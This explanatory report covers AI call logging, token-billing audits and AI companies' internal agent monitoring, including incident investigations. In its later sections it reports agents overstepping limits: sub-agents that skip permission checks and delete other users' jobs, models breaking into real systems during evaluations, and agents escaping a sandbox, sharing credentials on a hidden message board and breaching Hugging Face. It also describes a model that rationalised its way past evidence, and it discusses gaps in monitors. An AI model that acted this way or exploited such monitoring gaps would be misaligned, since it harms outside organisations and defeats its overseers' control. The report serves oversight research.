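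Sequence numbers can expose some missing entries, depending on when the harness assigns them. If the harness numbers each call before sending it, a lost record leaves a gap, such as a jump from 41 to 43. There is no gap for an unrecorded call if the harness assigns numbers only as it writes records. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems with several agents, uses separate channels for model calls, tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegation, each with its own sequence. The numbers can't be used to detect a call that bypasses its channel. To notice that the last call of the day is missing, the auditor also needs to know the final number assigned.

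### Records lost without an error

Most missing records have ordinary causes, and the product usually keeps working when they occur:

| Cause | What happens | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Full buffer | Records arrive faster than the program can send them, and it discards the excess | Count the discarded records and report the number separately |
| Exit before export | A short script ends while its last records are still in memory | Write a start record to disk before each call |
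| Interrupted stream | The user closes the window, and the code that would write the record after the last token never runs | Look for start records with no matching end |
| Disabled flag | A setting turns off logging for some of the traffic, as happened with the classifier log for Anthropic's contractors | Send regular probes, and set an alert for a fall in records per call |
| Changed format | A new version writes a kind of entry that the log reader doesn't recognise and skips | Count the entries the reader couldn't interpret |

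When a buffer fills up, the lost records can be concentrated in a short period. Suppose a program can buffer 2,000 records and send 100 a second, and a burst brings 300 calls a second for one minute. Of the burst's 18,000 records, the program sends 6,000, still holds 2,000 at the end, and discards the other 10,000. If the product makes a million calls that day, its coverage is still 99%, but more than half of the records from its busiest minute are gone. Of 3,000 probes spread evenly over the day, only about two would fall in that minute.

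An attacker can cause the same loss deliberately. Shah and Kathrotia warn that someone who controls what an agent reads could make it generate enough events to overflow the log's buffer. They list such flooding among the problems their scheme does not solve.

Interrupted streams also distort token counts. Many services send the token count with the last piece of a response. If the connection closes before then, the log may have no count, while the provider may still charge for the tokens it generated. Reconciliation then shows a difference in tokens even though the log has a record of the call.

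*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) offers a simple remedy for the changed-format problem. When LEDGER, a tool for reviewing the work of coding agents, finds a missing or unfamiliar entry, it writes a "coverage record" instead of skipping the entry. In the paper's test with Codex, LEDGER captured events with hooks, pieces of code that run at set points in a session. Hooks may miss some of the ways an agent can use a tool, so LEDGER also copies the session transcript and treats the transcript as authoritative.

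A stricter remedy is to let nothing happen without a record. When Oathpost can't record a decision, the client either refuses the tool call or writes a "gap marker" to disk before running it. Refusing suits payments and deletions. A gap marker is more sensible for a chat title, since the auditor can see that a record is missing and the user isn't interrupted.

In Shaw's tests on one laptop, saving the record first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second while keeping 99% of response times within half a second. The product in the earlier example, with 50 model calls a second, would come close to that limit, though it could divide its records among several chains.

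The rule also produces records of things that may not have happened. In the fault tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision but received no answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. In another test, when the system was slow, clients recorded 65 calls that Oathpost had also recorded. An auditor who matched the lists in only one direction would miss both kinds of extra record.

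### Auditing hidden calls and tokens

Checking a log against a provider's report assumes that the report is right. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues argue that customers often can't verify this, because they pay for operations they never see. A service made of several agents could split a task into needless model calls, or charge for calls it never made, and the customer would see only the answer and the bill. The paper proposes "call auditing" and "token auditing" to check the numbers of calls and tokens.

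In one set of measurements, OpenAI's o3 generated about 25 hidden reasoning tokens for every token of its answers, and o3-mini about 46. A log that counted only visible text would therefore include less than 4% of o3's output, even if it recorded every call. To include the rest, the log has to store the token count returned with each response. Comparing the sum of those counts with the total in the provider's report tests whether the log is complete, but not whether the provider counted honestly.

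Customers can try to estimate the number of hidden tokens, but the estimates are rough. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Depending on the dataset, only 20% to 29% of the predictions were within 25% of the true number. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), makes its estimates from the text of the prompt and answer.

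An auditor can do more with the provider's help. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider submits a hash that commits it to its hidden reasoning tokens. The auditor then spot-checks the tokens and tests whether they relate to the answer. This caught up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens.

Both methods were vulnerable to a provider that deliberately inflated its token counts, because the provider still controlled the evidence. *Token Inflation* (2026) reports simple tricks that raised the token count by as much as 1,469% on average under CoIn, and by 247% under PALACE when the auditor trusted the provider's data.

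Token counts can be disputed even when the text is visible, because a model can divide the same words into tokens in several ways. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), "Tangier, Morocco" can be four tokens or seven. The paper's test compares reported token counts with the average count the model would use for the same text, and adds up the evidence over many answers. It detected misreporting within about 70 answers, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are available for open models but usually not for commercial ones.

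Tests of real services have found several kinds of discrepancy. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent the same prompts to GPT-4o through ten commercial gateways. Eight charged the amount implied by their published prices and reported token counts, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. One of the eight reported 365,097 output tokens for a test that took 201,060 through the official service. Its bill matched its reported count, so comparing the two would not have revealed this difference. The gateway may have inflated the count or used a wordier model.

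Some services may pad their answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, asked each question twice, once with an added push towards a longer answer. The push should have little effect if a provider is already padding its answers, and it had little effect on seven of 15 commercial services. Padding produces real tokens, so a customer's log would still match the provider's report.

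Input token counts can also reveal text that the customer never sent. *AgentProv* (2026) counts a prompt's tokens locally and compares the result with the count the provider reports. A steady surplus in the provider's count suggests that the provider added something, such as a hidden system prompt. The paper found a constant surplus in nine services and a surplus that varied between calls in a tenth.

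As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose evidence that no single party controls. Each time a call passes from the harness to a broker (a gateway that chooses the provider), or from the broker to the provider, both sides sign and keep a record of the handoff. An auditor then requires exactly one billed receipt for every call that a provider accepted. If the broker leaves a call off the bill, the provider's copy of the handoff record can reveal the omission.

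In one test, attackers could sign false records with valid keys, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks. A log that authenticated each record separately accepted the first attack in all 100 trials. A simpler version of the auditor that matched handoffs to receipts also rejected every attack, so much of the protection seems to come from the matching.

The scheme failed in all 500 trials in which the harness and the broker worked together to hide a call. The audit passed each time because the evidence that reached the auditor was consistent. Many companies run both their harness and their gateway themselves, so agreement between the harness and gateway logs is weaker evidence of a complete record than agreement with the provider's log.

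### From recorded calls to reviewed calls

Suppose these tests show that a company records 98% of its calls, retains 95% of those records and reviews 25% of the calls it retains. Multiplying the stages, as before, gives the share of all calls that it reviews:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.23

The company can check this figure by sending one set of probes and looking for them in the log the same day, in storage just before the deletion date, and in the monitor's list of calls it has read. If the company sends 3,000 probes, about 700 should reach the monitor, and the result would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

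Suppose 2% of calls are missing from the record and the monitor reviews a quarter of the rest. Recording the missing calls would raise the share of all calls reviewed from 24.5% to 25%, while reviewing half of the recorded calls would raise it to 49%. But if the missing calls are all those made by one unlisted script, the monitor will read none of that script's calls at either review rate until they are recorded.

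## How much of their own traffic AI companies monitor

Few AI companies have published figures for the share of their calls that a monitor reviews. The published figures mostly cover the companies' own use of agents for work such as coding and research. They describe offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads an agent's transcript after the agent acts. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published information about their offline monitoring.

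### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, which here means an agent doing things that its users or OpenAI wouldn't want. Internal coding traffic is the work that coding agents do inside the company, so the figure excludes ChatGPT conversations and calls from customers' products.

The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and reasoning text (chain of thought). OpenAI also had several monitors read each run, including some older models, which helps if the newest model tends to overlook its own misbehaviour.

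More serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds can make 180 calls in that time. Review at this speed can stop a long run that has gone wrong but comes too late to prevent a quick deletion.

The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. This traffic isn't a random sample, so the gap could fall mostly on a few teams. If OpenAI's staff started a million agent runs in a month, fewer than 1,000 would go unmonitored, but those could include every run by a small team with its own harness.

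In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring, with the aim of covering all workloads in which a model has access to tools. That scope is sensible because a model without tools can only produce text.

How much this would cover depends on what counts as a workload. In the nine-call example, only the main model's two calls and the sub-agent's two calls have tools. All nine calls are covered if a workload is a whole task, but if it is a single call, the five without tools are left out, including the compaction that may have lost the user's instruction.

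By October the system had several levels of review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Activation probes are usually small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. They take little compute, so a company can apply them to far more traffic than an investigative agent could handle. Anyone reporting coverage for such a system should say which level of review they mean, since a run scored only by a probe has been checked fairly superficially.

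### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic has published more detail and lower numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, and ai.rud.is reproduces the sampling rates:

| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking from common agent harnesses | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's output only | All |
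| Responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

In extended thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it responds. One response can fall into more than one row, so the rates can't be added to get a total. For example, a coding agent's decision to delete a folder might always go to Opus 4.6 and also have a 25% chance of going to Opus 4.8.

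The rates also can't be averaged without knowing how much traffic each row contains. Suppose every call belonged to either the 25% row (impactful tool calls) or the 0.2% row. Opus 4.8 would read 2.7% of all calls if impactful tool calls made up a tenth of the traffic, and 22.5% if they made up nine-tenths.

About half of agent-harness tokens reach the prompt-and-output monitor at some point despite the 25% sampling rate, probably because each prompt repeats the history of the run. A web page that the agent reads at step 5 is still in the prompt at steps 6 and 7, so it reaches the monitor if any of those calls is sampled. The chance of this is 44% if two impactful tool calls follow (1 − 0.75²) and 58% if three do.

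A single call late in a run can therefore show the monitor most of that run. It won't include anything that compaction has removed, or the steps of a sub-agent that returned only a short report.

At a 0.2% sampling rate, the monitor reads one call in 500. If calls are sampled independently, the monitor has about a 4% chance of reading at least one call from a 20-call task. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened on the surface monitored at this rate.

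After the monitors flag a run, a second stage filters out false positives. About 50 trajectories, or records of an agent's steps, reach Anthropic's researchers each week for manual review. That figure can't be converted into a share of all runs, or of flagged runs, without knowing those totals.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover all agentic use. The public version of the report omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't judge how large the gaps are as a result.

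### What changed by August 31

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) announced that offline monitoring now covered "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It gave no new sampling rates, so it doesn't show whether the 0.2% in the table has changed.

The wording also allows exceptions, since "most" leaves out an unstated share and "frontier" probably excludes the small models that often do routing, page summaries and titles. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls could help with the kind of gap that OpenAI found in its custom set-ups.

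The larger change concerned evaluations, the tests that a company or its partners run on a model. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It concluded that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks internal evaluations in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A modified version runs in higher-risk training environments, although some of those environments were still paused at the end of August. Anthropic also asks outside organisations to continuously monitor the thinking, actions and network activity of the unreleased models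 they test with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

A live classifier like this can prevent harm that an offline monitor would only detect after the fact. But it checks for particular kinds of behaviour, so a run that passes it may not have had the broader review an offline monitor would give.

### Google and Meta

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and any of them could have silently withdrawn before that point.

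The report's executive summary gives no coverage figure for Google or Meta. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The missing figures are therefore not evidence that either company monitors more or less than the others.

METR concludes in a joint assessment that internal agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

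### Why the figures can't be ranked

It is tempting to put OpenAI's 99.9% next to Anthropic's 25% and conclude that OpenAI monitors four times as much. The published figures count different things:

| Figure | Unit | Surface | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 99.9% | Traffic | Internal coding | The full context, including reasoning |
| Anthropic, all | Responses with extended thinking | Common agent harnesses | Output only |
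| Anthropic, 25% | Impactful tool calls | Common coding harnesses | Prompt and output |
| Anthropic, about half | Tokens | Agent harnesses | Prompt and output, at some point in the run |

Anthropic could have announced only that it monitored every extended-thinking response from its common harnesses. If OpenAI had published a table in Anthropic's format, it might have shown 99.9% for coding and much lower rates for everything else. The figures are also five months apart, and both companies have changed their systems since.

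The choice of which surface to measure can change a coverage figure more than any difference in monitoring. Suppose a company's staff start 10,000 coding runs of 20 calls each and 2,000 research runs of 300 calls each. If the company monitors every coding run and 1% of the research runs, it covers 100% of coding traffic, 84% of all runs and 26% of all calls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so high coverage in one doesn't establish high coverage in the others.

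The depth of monitoring can vary just as widely within one exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including sub-agent logs, for unauthorised access to outside systems. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This was a sensible way to look for internet access, but the other 98.1% had no useful check for problems that leave no such sign, such as an agent quietly weakening a safety test.

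The denominator of a coverage figure can be wrong, as it was in the same investigation. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search left out other transcripts in which Claude also had access, including one with a further incident that even a complete review of the 141,000 would have missed.

Outsiders have had few chances to check the companies' figures. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's report, so they couldn't compare the sampling rates with the company's traffic. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, had access to OpenAI's code and monitor settings, and one of their main aims was to estimate the share of agentic work OpenAI monitored.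 Testers from METR have found weaknesses in both companies' systems. Anthropic's own account of an agent that deleted computing jobs also shows that sub-agents can go unmonitored.

GovAI's recommendations would make the figures easier to compare. It wants companies to report coverage for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, how many of those attacks the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble what a misaligned agent might do, because results from crude attacks are weak evidence about subtle ones.

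These figures matter because each stage of monitoring can miss attacks. If a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, a later filter passes 60% of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks they see, the whole system catches 43% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8). If the system covers only half of real traffic, and attacks are equally common in the unmonitored half, it would catch about 22%.

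According to GovAI, Anthropic reports the equivalent of the 90% figure but not how many attacks get past the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is a weak test if employees notice only the obvious cases.

### One completion or the whole run

Some of Anthropic's monitoring covers only the model's output, also called the completion. That can be enough when the output is plainly harmful or the model's reasoning contains an explicit plan. But whether an action is harmful often depends on something outside the output.

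Take the earlier case of a sub-agent that restarts a server because the main model left the user's restriction out of the task description. What a monitor could detect depends on what it reads:

| What the monitor reads | What it can tell |
|---|---|
| The sub-agent's last output | The agent restarted a server, but the monitor has no way to know whether it was allowed to |
| The same output with its prompt | The task was to fix the errors, so the restart looks authorised |
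| The main agent's run without the sub-agent's | The main model left out the user's instruction, but the restart appears only if the sub-agent reported it |
| The whole run with the sub-agent's | The user forbade a restart and the sub-agent made one |

In the second row, adding the prompt makes the monitor's judgement worse because the prompt gives an innocent explanation for the restart. The monitor needs the user's message, the task description and the restart together. These come from different calls with different histories, so the monitor can see them together only if the company has linked the sub-agent's records to the user's request.

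A monitor that reads completions in isolation can also miss harm that takes several steps. An agent might open a customer list, compress it and send the file to an outside address. The first two steps are ordinary work, and the third may look ordinary too if the output gives only a file name. A monitor that samples 5% of responses would almost never read all three.

Reading less is cheaper, of course, but whole runs needn't be the most expensive choice. In the earlier example of a hundred-call run, each step adds 1,000 tokens. If the model wrote 300 of them each time, the monitor would have to read roughly:

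| Method | Tokens to read |
|---|---|
| Every output without its prompt | 30,000 |
| The whole run once, after it ends | 100,000 |
| A quarter of the calls, each with its prompt | 1.3 million |
| Every call with its prompt | 5 million |

Reading the whole run once takes less than a tenth as many tokens as sampling a quarter of the calls. However, sampling lets the monitor raise an alarm during the run. A company could get most of both benefits by giving the monitor the new part of the run every few minutes. A very long run with many sub-agents may still exceed the monitor's context window, and a summary short enough to fit could leave out the instruction that matters.

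### Recording the monitors' own calls

A monitor that uses a language model makes model calls too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude returns a few tokens indicating whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review it, along with a one-sentence explanation. The method takes little extra compute because the server still has the processed conversation in its KV cache.

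On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment's wider coverage can make up for its weaker judgement. If the stronger classifier read a random 10% of conversations, it would find about 10% of the potentially harmful ones, while self-assessment of every conversation would find 78%. Zhang and colleagues use the method to detect misuse by customers. It would be less reliable against a misaligned model, which might deliberately report its own harmful behaviour as harmless.

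Coverage depends on whether the monitor's own calls are counted. If a product makes a million calls in a day and a monitor checks each one with a call of its own, the company's models answer two million calls. Coverage is 100% if only the product's calls count and 50% if the monitor's calls count too. The 50% figure isn't very informative, so it makes sense to leave the monitor's calls out when calculating coverage, but the log should still include them.

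Without those records, a company can't show which calls the monitor read, because a review that timed out would leave no flag, just like one that found nothing wrong. Such gaps matter for a figure as high as 99.9%. If traffic is steady, a monitor that fails for a total of 43 minutes in a 30-day month misses the entire 0.1% allowed. An offline monitor can read the missed calls later if the company knows which ones they were.

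The record of each review should identify the calls the monitor read, the monitor's model and instructions, the text it received and its verdict. If a new version of the instructions turns out to miss a certain kind of sabotage, the company can find the runs that version cleared and review them again. The company can also have people check a random sample of the runs the monitor cleared, so it doesn't need another monitor to read every verdict.

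## What investigators could not reconstruct after incidents

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their agents caused damage or their safeguards failed. Four of these disclosures contain enough detail to compare the records investigators had with those they needed. Only one of the four describes a case with no agent transcripts at all.

### Deleted jobs and no transcript

Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the AI use of an employee whose agent set off the deletion of many jobs (programs that people had set to run) on a sensitive computing cluster. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start sub-agents with a setting that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted the jobs.

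The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the deletion led to the agent's detection and shutdown. If a sub-agent had done something less visible, such as copying a file, Anthropic might never have found out.

Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs. To check this, an investigator would need the sub-agent's task description, the list of jobs it saw and the exact command it ran. Suppose its jobs were called "test-1" to "test-40" and it deleted every job whose name began with "test". The transcript would show a careless command that also matched other people's jobs. But if the sub-agent had first reasoned that other people's jobs were slowing down its own, the same deletions would look deliberate. The cluster's list of deleted jobs would be the same in both cases.

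Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. But in the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources. The wider monitoring it announced at the end of that month may or may not cover sessions like the one that went unrecorded here.

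Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much such gaps matter. Anthropic rates the risk as low partly because it thinks a seriously misaligned model would probably get caught. It says that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When it asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these. thezvi is unconvinced, and wants a loud alarm whenever someone or something turns a monitor off. That alarm wouldn't have helped here, because nobody had turned anything off. The employee's sessions had never been in the log, and the sub-agents ended up in the gap without having to look for it.

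Outside review can't fill this gap either. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. Wider access would have let the reviewers question the employee, but no transcript existed for them to read.

### Eleven months without classifier flags

The contractor case involved Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people outside the company talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors couldn't have screened out someone who wanted help with a biological weapon.

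From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block such help were off for all of this traffic, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a flag intended only for internal use disabled both the classifiers and their log.

An empty list of classifier flags can mean that no contractor asked about biological weapons, or that no classifier was checking. A regular probe would have shown which was true. Even counting the flags might have raised suspicion, since Anthropic's later review flagged 1,197 transcripts, an average of three to four a day. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but several months with none would have looked odd.

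Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports what led Anthropic to discover the problem. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

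Because Anthropic had kept the contractors' transcripts, it could run another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message they had sent. Staff then read some of the flagged transcripts:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get harmful answers on purpose | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
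| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about the 62. The review of the red-teaming transcripts is weaker. Anthropic admits in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been real attempts to get help, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Staff might also have mistaken such a transcript for diligent testing.

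Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack, partly because most conversations were short. It expects meaningful help with a weapon to take weeks of repeated interaction. thezvi disputes the general point because someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

The review couldn't restore the missing record, because Sonnet 5's verdicts show what a newer model rates as high-risk rather than what the original classifiers would have flagged or blocked at the time. The review also came too late to stop anyone. But if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, investigators couldn't have reviewed most of the eleven months.

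Anthropic also corrected its previous risk report, which was published in February while the classifiers were still off and hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the February risk from its models as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist, and that it disclosed this one partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern and is troubled by how long such mistakes tend to last.

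### The transcripts outside the search

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of outside organisations, and published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

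The evaluations all came from the same outside partner. Claude was given a fictional target to break into and told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic had complete transcripts of these runs, including the models' reasoning, but nobody noticed the break-ins until the search in July.

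Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling files for METR and found a fourth incident in them. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so its transcript had existed for about seven months.

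When Anthropic prepared the files for METR, it had to draw up a second list of relevant transcripts, which didn't match the first. This accidentally tested whether the first list was complete. If the company had kept its own search private, it would have had less reason to make another list.

Anthropic lacked a reliable record of which runs had reached the internet. A log of the connections each environment actually made would have been much better evidence than its intended settings. Storing those settings with each transcript wouldn't have helped, because the intended setting was "no internet".

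The wider search that followed covered 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful control, but a search that detects 80% of incidents would find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The four were also alike, since they came from one partner's evaluations. The result is good evidence that there aren't many more incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence that there are none.

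In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs in its first search covered. The office also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, but the fourth incident showed that there were more.

thezvi's criticism is broader: Anthropic gave its models unintended internet access 141,006 times and didn't notice until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. The number overstates the case a little, since Anthropic counted runs in which it believed Claude *could* have reached the internet. But the complaint about not noticing is fair. The break-ins were real, and transcripts of all of them were sitting in storage.

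### What complete transcripts couldn't settle

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they were using was simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they believed this. By September, it had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

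Anthropic's researchers changed some of the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from the point of the change, a method called resampling. If a model acted because it thought the target was fake, evidence that the target is real should make it stop.

Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, mostly didn't stop. Clearer signs that the environment was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

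Resampling also changed researchers' understanding of the other models. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, which looks like good behaviour in the transcript. When researchers reran it, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Claude Opus 4.7 had known its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.

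Such experiments aren't possible for the deleted jobs, because Anthropic has no transcript to restart from. A transcript might not have settled the question either, since a sub-agent that wrote "I'm deleting only my own jobs" could have been mistaken, or rationalising like Mythos 5.

Misleading reasoning can also defeat a monitor that reads everything. Anthropic tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three main incidents:

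| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The offline monitor missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitoring every call wouldn't have helped. The monitor would probably have done better with a separate record of the network connections, which didn't depend on the model's description of its environment.

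Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to more strongly isolated environments and has unreleased models search those environments for ways out. These changes are in addition to the live classifier for evaluations.

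### Signals that nobody connected at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 prompted Anthropic's search. Agents in cybersecurity evaluations got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their evaluation tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

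OpenAI's technical report traces the problem back to the spring. OpenAI ran a server from which agents could download software packages. In May, agents in separate training runs began to leave notes there for one another. The first asked whether any other agent had a certain missing file. Over time the notes became a message board, where agents shared credentials and methods. People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times before the break-in:

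| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation that was using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
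| July 5 | The package server had failed, and responders found that someone had taken over its administration | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and the evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to an evaluation | OpenAI investigated, stopped the evaluation and found the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 |

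Responders had described the agents' message board on June 27, but when OpenAI rebuilt the server, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the evaluations resuming, and later on July 8 they set up a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, two weeks after the June alert and six days after the July one.

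The last alert, on July 19, was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in by matching records. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also come across the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company had enough evidence to reconstruct the whole incident alone.

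Attribution was also difficult because OpenAI had given many workloads the same login for the package server. As with the two sub-agents that shared a key, the login didn't show which agent had written a note. OpenAI could later say which model had taken many of the actions, presumably because it also had transcripts of the individual runs. It removed the shared login from new workloads in early July, before it knew about the break-in.

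The message board also carried information between runs that would have looked unrelated in a trace. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from this group. A reviewer reading one run would have seen an agent struggling with a hard task, and would have needed the combined records to see that unsolved tasks were leading agents in many runs to the board.

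### Reasoning that the monitors hadn't read

OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and has since reviewed millions of past runs. But its reasoning monitors had focused on internal coding, while these agents were in training and evaluation. The 99.9% coverage figure that OpenAI announced in March could have been accurate even if it included none of this activity.

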